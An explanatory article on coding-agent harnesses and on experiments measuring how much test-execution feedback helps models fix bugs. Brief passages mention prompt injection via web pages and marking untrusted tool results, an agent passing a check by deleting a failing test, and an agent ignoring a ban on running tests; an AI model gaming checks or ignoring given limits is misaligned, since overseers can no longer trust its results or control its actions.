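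Many tools have the model specify an edit by giving the exact old text and its replacement instead of line numbers, so an earlier change that shifted the lines doesn't spoil the next edit. The old text must usually occur exactly once. If the model tried to replace just `PAGE_SIZE`, which occurs three times, the example harness would reject the edit and return an error with that count. The model can then try again with a longer piece of text. If Gemini CLI cannot find a match, it uses another model call to repair the request.

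In the example harness, the observation from a shell command begins with the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. Zero normally means success. The program's ordinary output comes next, followed by its error output. The exit code can show whether a command failed when the text is unclear, but it can also mislead. If the model runs the tests and pipes the output through another command to shorten it, the shell normally reports the exit code of that second command, which may be zero even though the tests failed.

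The example harness keeps the first 25,000 characters of long output and adds a note that it cut the rest. The exit code is kept because it comes first. But many test programs print their summary of failures at the end, and error output comes after ordinary output, so the cut can remove the most useful parts. Keeping some text from both ends would avoid this loss, although the explanation for a failure might still be in the middle.

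The example harness also returns errors in its own tools as text. If a file does not exist or a command runs for more than 120 seconds, the harness catches the error and puts its type and message in the observation instead of crashing. The model can then correct the file name or choose a shorter command. A false success message would prevent this. In one mode, Agentless answers every edit request with "File is successfully edited", whatever the request contains, and processes the edits later. The exchange looks like a tool call and an observation, but the reply contains no information about the file.

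Some harnesses add information that the model did not request. After an edit, OpenCode attaches diagnostics from a language server, the kind of program that underlines mistakes in a code editor, so the observation that confirms the edit can also include errors such as a misspelled name or a wrong type. Diagnostics can often catch a leftover use of an old function name, but they would not have caught the broken sales report, because requesting page 0 is valid Python.

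Web pages need more conversion because their source contains layout instructions, scripts and menus that would use up tokens without helping the model. A harness usually extracts the plain text or converts the page to Markdown, a text format that marks headings and links with a few symbols. Claude Code's `WebFetch` tool converts the page to Markdown and then has a smaller model answer a question about it. The main model sees only that answer, which saves tokens but can lose details that the question didn't cover. Conversion fails when a page shows its content only after someone clicks a button. Of the thirteen agents that Rombaut examined, only OpenHands has a built-in browser that the model can operate.

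A web page or file can also contain text that looks like an instruction to the agent. Hermes puts markers around tool results from untrusted sources and alters any text inside that imitates the markers. The markers show the model where the outside material begins and ends, but the model still has to treat that material as information, not as a command.

### Tool calls written as code

In the loops described so far, every tool result enters the context. Some harnesses instead let the model write a script that makes the tool calls. The script receives the results, works on them and prints what the model needs to see. In the catalogue example, the model could look for code that requests page 0 with a script like this, where `search` and `read` are tools:

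```python
for name in search("get_page("):
    for line in read(name).splitlines():
        if "get_page(" in line and ", 0)" in line:
            print(name, line.strip())
```

If 40 files use the function, the script reads all 40, but the observation might contain only the matching line from `reports.py`. With ordinary tool calls, the full contents of every file the model read would enter the context. The script makes 41 tool calls in one step, so a count of steps can greatly understate how much work an agent did.

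Codex has a mode of this kind that runs the model's script in V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome. Anthropic offers developers a version called programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes Python that runs in a sandbox. When the script reaches a tool call, it pauses while the developer's program runs the tool. The script then receives the result and continues, and only its final output goes to the model. OpenCode has an experimental mode that applies the idea to tools from MCP servers. The model sees a single tool for running scripts instead of a definition for every MCP tool, which also saves space in the context.

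Shell commands already allow a simple form of this. With only `bash`, mini-SWE-agent can search a project, pass the matches to a second command that filters them, and return a few lines. Scripts extend the technique to tools that are not shell commands, such as a company's issue tracker.

The saving depends on whether the model can specify in advance what to look for. The script above would miss a call written as `get_page(sales, number=0)`, and its output would not show the omission. A model that read the same files through ordinary tool calls might detect the different spelling. Scripts suit counting, filtering and other work with a predictable result. When the cause of a problem is still unknown, the model may need an unexpected detail from the full output.

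## Arguments about agency and feedback

In Aider, the harness checks each edit and returns any errors to the model, but the model never chooses an action. Whether Aider counts as an agent depends on the definition, and that is a separate question from why returning the errors should help. Answering the second question requires a description of the run that doesn't use the word "agent".

### Four definitions and four systems

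Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls collecting 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on the one that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal implies that the loop has a stopping condition, and it can come from a user or another model. Willison distinguishes this technical sense from human agency. People form their own goals and are accountable for their actions, and in Willison's view agents of this kind do neither.

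Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the order of work. In a workflow the developer's code fixes the path in advance, while in an agent the model directs the process and chooses the tools. A system that loops can still be a workflow, as in one of Anthropic's examples, where one model call writes a translation and another criticises it, repeatedly.

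The formula "Agent = Model + Harness" comes from Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, on the blog of the software company LangChain. Trivedy counts everything that isn't the model as harness. A model alone is not an agent, according to Trivedy, and the harness makes it one by, for example, keeping a record of the work, running tools, returning the results and enforcing limits. But Trivedy notes that ordinary chat software is also a harness, since it keeps the earlier messages and adds new ones in a loop. Taken literally, the formula would make every chatbot an agent, so agents have to be distinguished from chatbots by what their harnesses provide.

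The oldest of the four views is in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook. They define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected that this definition covers every program, if input counts as perceiving and output as acting. They added several conditions, including that the system's actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because the payslips it prints don't normally change its next input, but Franklin and Graesser admit that a thermostat passes.

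The table applies the definitions to four simple systems.

| System | Willison | Anthropic | Model + harness | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single completion: the model writes a patch and stops | No | No | No | Yes |
| One-test script: a script requests a patch, runs the tests once and shows the user the result | No | No, a workflow | Yes by the formula, no by Trivedy's list | Yes |
| Self-directed loop: the model chooses each command after reading the last result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
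| Blind loop: the model chooses each command, but every result comes back blank | Yes by the wording | Yes by the wording | Yes by the formula, no by Trivedy's list | Yes |

The textbook definition accepts all four, so it's useless for sorting them. The textbook presents the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not for sorting them, and remarks that treating a pocket calculator as an agent is possible but doesn't help anyone understand it. The definition does usefully direct attention to what a system can perceive, which matters a great deal for the blind loop.

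Anthropic's distinction is the most useful to a developer, because a system that sets its own number of steps is harder to budget for and predict. But control comes in degrees, so the dividing line is partly a convention, and a developer could reasonably put it elsewhere. For example, Hermes lets the model choose its commands but refuses a final reply if nothing has checked the changed code, and AutoCodeRover lets the model act freely within stages that the harness controls.

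Willison's definition is easy to apply to source code, but it describes what a system can do, and a particular run may do less. If a user asks Claude Code what a Python error means and the model answers immediately, that run is a single completion. The formula correctly implies that changing the harness changes the agent, but people disagree about where the harness ends, and different boundaries are sensible for different purposes. Trivedy includes the tools in the harness. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts them as part of the environment, so that when every agent has the same tools, any difference in results comes from the model or the scaffold.

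The blind loop shows that the short definitions don't fully state what their authors mean. Willison explains that the harness feeds each tool's outcome back to the model, and Anthropic calls it crucial for an agent to get "ground truth" from its environment at each step, so both would probably reject a system that returns only blanks. *What is an agent?* includes this requirement in its definition, which says that the model decides each next step from the last result. Franklin and Graesser consider a close parallel, a robot with only visual sensors in a place without light, and conclude that it isn't an agent there. The textbook is more lenient. It describes a dung beetle that carries a ball of dung to plug its nest and, if the ball is taken away, goes through the motions of plugging the nest anyway. The textbook still classes the beetle as an agent, though a fragile one.

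"Loop" therefore covers two separate properties. One is that the model chooses the next action, and the other is that results affect what happens next. The blind loop has only the first property, and Aider has only the second. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, uses the second property, feedback, as its test and excludes fixed scripts that don't revise their behaviour as observations change. Aider passes that test but is closer to a workflow under Anthropic's distinction, and both classifications are consistent with how it works.

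### The run as a decision process

Researchers usually describe a run as a partially observed decision process. At step *t* the environment is in some state *s*ₜ, which includes every file and running program, whether or not the model has seen them. The model sees only observations, and its next action depends on the history of actions and observations so far:

```
history:          h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, ..., a_(t-1), o_t)
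next action:      a_t ~ π( · | h_t )
new state:        s_(t+1) ~ T( · | s_t, a_t )
new observation:  o_(t+1) ~ Z( · | s_(t+1), a_t )
```

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from", and the bar means "given". The policy π gives the probability of each possible action. *T* describes how an action changes the environment, and *Z* describes what the agent then observes. In the catalogue repair, *o*₀ is the user's request, *a*₀ is the call to read `products.py`, and *o*₁ is the text of the file. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the history the same way but adds a reward after each action. A coding agent normally gets no reward while working, so this version omits it.

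*Belief-State Engine* (2026) breaks the policy into three parts. One function turns the history into text, the language model continues the text, and another function extracts an action from the continuation. In a coding tool, the harness supplies both functions. The policy therefore consists of the model and the harness together, which is the best argument for Trivedy's formula. *Belief-State Engine* also notes that prompting a model to reason at length, reflect or keep notes changes only the model's input or how the harness reads its output. The policy is still a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given a history. Reflection can make better use of the observations already in that history, but it can't add new ones.

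A single completion is the special case with one step, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) sets it out. The blind loop looks very different but is nearly the same thing. If every observation is blank, the history contains only the request and the model's own earlier actions, and the probability of the whole run is

π(*a*₀ | *o*₀) × π(*a*₁ | *o*₀, *a*₀) × π(*a*₂ | *o*₀, *a*₀, *a*₁) × …

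A language model generates any long text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it. So one completion could, in principle, list the same commands with the same probabilities. Any advantage of calling the model thirty times instead of once therefore has to come from the observations.

Without a loop, a single completion could still respond to test results if it were a script that runs the tests and contains a different response for each possible result. This works well for one or two results. But if each of 30 steps could return any of ten observations, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences, and the script would need a response for every sequence that called for different treatment. In a loop, the model only has to respond to the sequence that occurs.

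### What an observation can contribute

The simplest benefit is that the model can learn facts it could not otherwise know. Suppose the history doesn't give the name of the function in `products.py`, and 20 names are equally plausible. A single completion then gets the name right 5% of the time, however good the model is, whereas a model that can read the file can find the name there. The textbook calls this information gathering and compares it to looking both ways before crossing a road, which doesn't change the traffic but improves the next decision.

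Detecting errors differs from supplying new facts, because the model may have had all the facts and still made a mistake, such as misplacing a bracket. A very careful model could find the bracket by rereading the code, so running the code helps less with such mistakes as models improve. The broken sales report in the catalogue example involved both, since the failed test exposed an error by supplying a new fact about another file.

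Observations also help the model decide when to stop. Stopping is an action in the decision process, so the choice to stop improves with the history, as the choice of any other action does. If a renaming affects 12 places in a project and the model has correctly changed 11, a search for the old name would show that the work isn't finished. Without the search, the model has to decide whether to stop based only on its own record of what it did.

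### Thirty decisions

A calculation shows how much error detection could help. Suppose a task takes 30 decisions, all of which have to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.97. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%.

If the loop reveals 80% of the errors and the model repairs 90% of those, 72% of errors are removed, and the chance that a decision ends up wrong falls from 3% to 0.84%. The chance of a fully correct result is then 0.9916³⁰, or about 78%. Feedback almost doubles the success rate, even though the model is no better at its first attempt.

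Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the decisions are independent, and in real programming they aren't. If the model misreads the request at the third step, the next ten steps may all be wrong. This clustering can help the run without feedback, because at the same average accuracy it leaves more runs with no errors. In the extreme case where all 30 decisions are right or wrong together, 97% of runs succeed. But if one error makes others more likely, the average accuracy falls. Anthropic warns of such compounding errors in its advice on agents.

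The calculation also assumes that a model has to find an error before it can fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested detection and correction separately on mathematics problems. The models detected between 10% and 82% of their errors, but the Claude model that detected 10% corrected 29%. Hints about an error's location made every model do worse. The 80% and 90% above are therefore best read as a single figure, the 72% of errors that end up fixed.

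A bigger omission is false alarms. A test may fail because the test is wrong, or the model may doubt code that was fine, and the "repair" then introduces an error. If *p* is the chance that a decision is right at first, *q* the share of errors that end up fixed, and *f* the share of right decisions that the loop spoils, the chance that a decision ends up right is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

With *f* at 1%, the success rate for the whole task drops from 78% to 58%. With *f* at 2.5% it is 37%, which is worse than having no feedback. Such small values of *f* do so much damage because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 32 to 1. The better the model, the more lopsided this becomes:

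| Chance that a decision is right at first | All 30 right without feedback | All 30 right with feedback, no false alarms | Value of *f* at which feedback stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 40% | 78% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 74% | 92% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 99% | 0.07% |

On these assumptions, a stronger model gains less from error detection on the same task and needs a more reliable check to gain anything. The gain is larger on longer tasks. At 300 decisions, even the model with 99.9% accuracy per decision would succeed only 74% of the time without feedback.

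### Correcting errors without outside feedback

A model could also look for errors by reviewing its own answer without tools. If that worked well, much of the loop would be unnecessary. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this intrinsic self-correction and tested it with three calls to the model, which answers a question, reviews its answer, and answers again with the review in its context. A second round adds two more calls. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

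| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key used to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

In the last column, the experimenters stopped the process as soon as the model's answer matched the key, as some earlier studies had done. Review could therefore never change a right answer to a wrong one, so *f* was zero. Without this stopping rule, every gain became a loss. On multiple-choice questions, being asked to continue also reveals that the last option was wrong. GPT-4 was tested on samples of 200 questions, so its four-point drop on GSM8K is only eight questions. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA was measured on the full set of 1,221.

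*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on self-correction. It found that models could generally improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, but seldom produced such feedback when prompted to criticise themselves, except in tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. Some of the apparent successes had started from poor instructions. In one sentence-writing task, the published scores rose from 44 to 67 after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

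The survey also distinguishes between search engines and code execution as sources of outside help. A search engine can improve the first answer too, so a study that allows searching only during correction overstates the benefit of correction. Running code is a fairer test because the model has to write something before there is anything to run.

Those experiments used models that wrote little or no reasoning before answering. In a later addition to the survey, Kamoi and colleagues describe o1, which OpenAI trained to recognise its own mistakes and refine its reasoning. Such models make some of their corrections inside the completion, before any harness could intervene. It is less clear how much these corrections contribute. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in a model's reasoning with its final answer. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8%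 of the tokens and improved accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%. This comparison leaves out corrections the model made before its first candidate, so the accuracy figure understates the total gain.

Newer models do gain from a separate review on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on SAT problems, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. It changed right answers to wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases.

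On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, checking an answer takes about as much knowledge as finding it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed its answers there, it changed 10.6% of them from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of just over one point. It made 27% of its initially correct answers wrong, far above any value of *f* in the calculation. Stav and colleagues didn't compare reviewing with making more attempts, and they didn't test code writing, so the results don't show how well a current model would review its own patch.

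Open-ended work may be harder still. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models wrote new items for a reasoning test. Pass rates rose after the models reflected on their failures, but 85% of the attempts repeated the same kind of failure. Reasoning models did no better than the others. In one case, o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying existing items in its reasoning, then settled on an item that broke it.

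The blanket claim of 2023 therefore no longer holds. A current model can often correct itself when it can check its work by reasoning, as it can for many programming errors. But the formal argument still applies to facts outside the history. Before the model had any information about `reports.py`, it could not have established through review alone that the file requested page 0.

### Errors that the check cannot see

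Tests supply the outside signal that self-review lacks. In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) therefore recommends loops for problems with clear success criteria and writes that a good test suite greatly increases the value of a coding agent. The loop is then limited by what the tests can detect. In the 30-decision example, suppose the model repairs every error that the tests reveal. The 20% of errors that the tests miss remain, so the success rate is 0.994³⁰, or about 83%, and further steps cannot raise it. The other 17% of runs end with passing tests and wrong code, as did the two tasks that Ark failed.

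A model may also satisfy the check without doing the work, as a coding agent would if it deleted the failing test. The textbook gives a similar example of a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it collects, and can raise its score by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the adequacy of such checks as an open problem, along with semantic errors that running the code doesn't reveal. Anthropic advises that human review remains crucial even where automated tests exist.

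The average of 80% can also hide large differences between projects. Suppose that in four projects out of five the tests reveal every error, and in the fifth they reveal none. If the model repairs 90% of the revealed errors, it succeeds 91% of the time in the well-tested projects and 40% in the fifth, where the tests pass on every run, including the 60% in which the code is wrong.

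## Experiments that give or withhold execution results

The thirty-decision calculation used invented rates for how many errors the tests reveal and how often a repair breaks correct code. A controlled experiment measures the effect of execution results directly, without assuming these rates. Researchers have run such experiments since 2022, but most of the early ones also changed another variable.

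### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on tasks that involved no programming: two sets of questions that it could research in Wikipedia, a text game set in a household, and a simulated online shop. Each prompt contained worked examples of reasoning, actions and observations. When the reasoning was deleted from the examples, the model only acted, and when the actions and observations were deleted, it only reasoned. The scores are percentages, and those for the household game come from the best of six sets of examples.

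| Condition | HotpotQA (questions) | Fever (fact checking) | ALFWorld (household game) | WebShop (shopping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Both | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

Comparing "both" with "reasoning only" shows that outside information had a mixed effect. Wikipedia searches raised accuracy by 4.6 points on Fever and lowered it by 2 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without searches and none of the failures with searches. But the model with searches made more reasoning errors, such as repeating the same step, and some of its searches returned nothing useful.

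The larger gains in the game and the shop come from comparing acting with reasoning to acting without it. The model received observations in both cases, so these gains are not evidence about feedback. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the role of the reasoning and attributes the success on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resemble the test problems.

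*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) applied the comparison to code. A model wrote a program, received feedback and could revise the program up to ten times. One task was to translate 560 functions from C++ to Python, and the other was a set of 500 short Python problems called MBPP. In one version the harness ran tests and used the results as feedback. In the other, the model had to judge its own code, for example by explaining it line by line. The table gives the best score from several ways of wording the feedback. (Codex here is an early OpenAI model, not the present tool.)

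| Model and task | First program | Revised without running code | Revised with test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, translation | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| GPT-3.5, translation | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4, translation | 77.3 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6 | 69.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 76.4 | 80.6 |

GPT-4's translations improved by 1.1 points without execution and 13.1 points with it. That is a large effect, but the translation task's conditions favored revision. The model had all ten tests for each function, and the harness asked for a revision only if a test failed, so the model could not break a correct program by trying to repair it. The answer key similarly kept the model from changing correct answers in the experiments on self-correction. On MBPP, the model saw one of three tests and had to decide for itself whether the program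 was right. Revision with test results still improved every model's score by 4 to 5 points more than revision without them.

Revising a program takes extra model calls, which could instead produce fresh attempts. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared the two approaches while keeping the total number of programs, including repairs, equal. When GPT-4 was tested on 300 programming puzzles, variety among the first attempts mattered more than the number of repairs for each. Writing ten programs and one repair for each solved 1.05 times as many puzzles as writing 20 independent programs. Writing two programs and ten repairs for each solved 0.97 times as many as writing 22 independent programs.

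Both methods ran the tests, but the independent attempts used the results only to recognise a correct program, while the repairs also used the error messages. The comparison therefore measures how much the error messages add to a pass or fail result. The messages added little because the models were poor at working out what had gone wrong. When human programmers explained the failures to GPT-4, the share of its repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

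Picking the one good program out of 20 requires a full set of tests, but someone who reports a bug usually has none that detect it. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) had the model write the tests. In its fixed pipeline, GPT-4o narrowed the search from files to lines, wrote 40 candidate patches and wrote candidate tests to reproduce the bug. The harness then ran the tests and chose a patch. Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (32%) at $0.70 per issue, while SWE-agent with the same model resolved 18.3% at $2.53 per issue. Some commercial systems scored higher, up to 43%, but no open-source agent in the comparison did.

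Running code accounted for 19 of the pipeline's 96 fixes, even though the model never saw the output of a failed patch. The pipeline resolved 77 issues when it chose the most common patch without running anything, 81 when it also used the project's existing tests, and 96 when it added tests that the model had written. Of the 213 model-written tests that reproduced the reported problem, only 94 showed it as solved once the official fix was applied. The harness could tolerate wrong tests because it gave priority to the existing tests and ignored the new test if no patch passed it.

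### Withholding execution from agents

Comparing an agent's score with that of a pipeline like Agentless can't isolate the value of execution, because the two differ in many other ways. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed only each agent's access to execution.

They first counted how often agents run tests when they are free to do so. In 7,745 public trajectories from SWE-bench Lite and Verified, covering four agents and twelve models, agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. The average ranged from 2.0 for mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. Tests passed more often late in a trajectory than early, as expected after the agent has edited the code.

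The experiment used the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified. Three agents attempted each task at five levels of access, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model that anyone can download.

At the lowest level, the prompt forbade the agent to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers didn't install the project's dependencies. At the next two levels, the agent had a budget of one or three points; a test run used one point and a script used 0.3. The fourth level allowed any number of runs, with a reminder that each has a cost. The fifth had no restriction. The table gives resolve rates in per cent, and its last column compares the lowest level with the fifth.

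| Agent and benchmark | None | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Cost reminder | Unrestricted | Tokens saved with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 56% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 | 62% |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 | 14% |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 | 1% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 26% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 68% |

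Unrestricted execution raised the share of tasks solved by the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, by an average of 1.25 percentage points. The largest difference was three points, and on Lite, Codex solved one more task without execution than with it. Claude Code also finished in about half the time when it could not run the project. Codex saved much less time because it ran only about three tests per task even when execution was allowed. A company that doesn't use execution also doesn't need to maintain a working test environment for every project.

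The middle columns are harder to interpret because nothing enforced the budgets. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code attempted 6.4 per task on Lite and OpenCode attempted 12.9, more than OpenCode's 10.7 with no restriction. These columns therefore show the effect of an instruction to limit test runs, not of an actual limit. To explain OpenCode's best scores, Lin and colleagues suggest that unrestricted test output fills the model's context window of 65,000 tokens, so that OpenCode often fails to produce a patch. The attempt counts cast doubt on this explanation, as does the fact that on Lite, OpenCode used more tokens under the budget of one than without restriction and still produced more patches.

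### How small the difference could be

Lin and colleagues checked the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two conditions had different outcomes. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant. On Verified, for example, Claude Code solved nine tasks only with execution and six only without it. If execution made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 61% of the time.

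A result that isn't significant can still hide a real difference, so they also ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a gap of five points or more. Only Codex on Verified passed. The other five comparisons, with 100 tasks each, were not precise enough. Pooling the commercial agents' 400 pairs of attempts improves precision a little. In 21 pairs the agent succeeded only with execution, and in 16 it succeeded only without it. Treating the pairs as independent gives a rough 95% range of −1.7 to +4.2 points for the benefit of execution, which excludes a large average benefit on these tasks but not a modest one.

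Claude Code's figures may also understate the benefit, because the agent sometimes ignored the ban. Under the ban, it attempted about 0.8 test runs per task, and roughly half of those gave a usable result. Without the ban, it got about five usable results per task. To check whether the forbidden runs mattered, the researchers repeated the Verified tasks with test commands blocked in the tool itself. Claude Code then solved 63 tasks, compared with 67 when unrestricted. In the 84 Verified tasks where it had fully obeyed the original ban, the gap was 4.8 points. With so few tasks, neither gap is large enough to establish a benefit, but both are larger than the one-point gap on Lite, the study's most quoted comparison.

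### Why the test results changed so little

Execution can help an agent find the faulty code, but these agents seldom needed that help. In tasks that a commercial agent solved both with and without execution, it edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition. More than half of the commercial agents' runs contained only one edit, and if that edit was right, a test could only confirm it.

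Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed in both conditions and examined the unrestricted runs in which it had tested its patch. At least one of the agent's own test runs had passed in 65 of Claude Code's 80 such runs (81%) and in all 52 of Codex's. In these cases, the agent had seen a test pass for a patch that later failed the official tests, so it had no reason to continue.

"At least one" is a weak criterion for these percentages, since an agent can pass an irrelevant test and fail the one that matters. The study's main results also list 58 tasks that Claude Code failed in both conditions, but this analysis starts from 84. And OpenAI's review found that some official tests in SWE-bench are faulty. Still, the pattern matches the formal argument that extra steps can't remove an error that the check doesn't detect.

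OpenCode had a different problem. Only 90 of its failed runs included any test after an edit, and a test passed in 10 of those. The tests usually told the model correctly that its edit had not worked, but it still could not produce a working fix.

### The loop was still there

The ban removed test results and left the rest of the loop in place. An agent could still search the project, read files, make edits and reread the edited files, over as many steps as it needed, and could run short commands in a basic Python interpreter. In the catalogue example, it could still have found the call in `reports.py` by searching. The experiment therefore measures how much test output adds for an agent that can already read the code, and is not evidence that a single completion would do as well.

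Removing the whole loop can lower scores far more. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested models on practical exam tasks with office software. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 68.8%, 32.6 points above the same model without the agent. But the agent also had more tools and more chances to repair its work, so the paper warns against crediting the gain to debugging alone. Office tasks also favour the loop more than bug fixes do, because a program that produces a document can crash and give the model an error to read. The agents' programs ran successfully in 98% to 99% of cases, and their remaining mistakes were mostly in fine details that cause no crash, such as exact colours and style names.

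### Limits of the result

The 200 tasks come from well-known open-source projects such as Django, Flask and SymPy. A model that was trained on much of this code may be able to predict how the parts fit together without running them. In a company's private project, the same model would have to work out how the parts connect, and a failed test is one way to do so.

The model may also have memorized the fix itself. Lin and colleagues compared the patches that an agent wrote with and without execution. The patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, which is evidence against word-for-word recall. But a model that has memorized only the idea of a fix can write it differently each time and still have little need for a test. Lin and colleagues also point out that the training of OpenCode's model ended before SWE-bench Verified was released. However, Verified was selected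 from an older collection of public issues, so the model could still have seen them in training. That model also solved so few tasks that there was little for execution to change.

The scoring can also hide a benefit of running code. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), weak official tests allow agents to pass 5.3% of the tasks in Verified and 7.7% of those in Lite without solving the issue. If an agent runs its code and fixes a flaw that these tests miss, its score does not rise.

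All the tasks are bug reports, and most have short solutions. Of the 100 Verified tasks, 62 have an official fix that changes a single place in the code. By the earlier calculation, feedback should matter more as the number of decisions grows. The study found no such trend, and for Claude Code it found the opposite. On the 13 tasks whose official fix changes at least four places, the agent solved six without execution and three with it. A difference of three tasks is too small to refute the prediction, and even these fixes are short compared with building a new feature. The researchers note that making a program faster or finding a security flaw may depend more on running the code.

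The commercial models date from 2025, and execution results could help newer models either more or less. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a test to catch, but it may also write better tests and use their results better.

### Asking for more tests or fewer

An agent can run the project's existing tests or write its own. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied test writing in 5,000 runs of mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Models varied widely in how often they wrote tests. GPT-5.2 created a new test file in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking did so in 97.6% of its runs and solved 63.4%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that writing tests is useless.

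The more informative part of the study changed the prompt but not the model. Two models were told to write at least one new test file, and two were told to write none. Each model attempted all 500 issues.

| Model | Instruction | Solved with the usual prompt | Solved with the instruction | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
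| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

The largest change was 13 issues, or 2.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs, which makes a difference of a few issues hard to detect. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Chen and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the two ways of working are equally effective. Both models that stopped writing tests did slightly worse, though at a much lower cost.

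The instruction to write no test files was also less restrictive than the ban on execution, because an agent could still run the project's tests or try a line of code in the shell. Kimi K2 Thinking did not always follow the instruction and still wrote test files on 151 of the 500 tasks.

The models often used these files to print what the code did and then judged the output themselves, rather than relying on written checks. For each of the five models that wrote enough of these files to analyse, lines that print a value outnumbered lines that check one. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print lines and 5 checks per solved task.

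*SWT-Bench* (2024) found that SWE-agent's patches were more than twice as likely to be correct if they passed a test that the agent had written and that had failed before the patch. This is consistent with the small effects in the prompt experiment, because a test can identify the better patches without helping the agent improve the worse ones. Agentless benefited from imperfect tests because it had 40 patches to choose from, whereas an agent with one patch has to use a failed test to repair that patch.

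### Newer models and less familiar code

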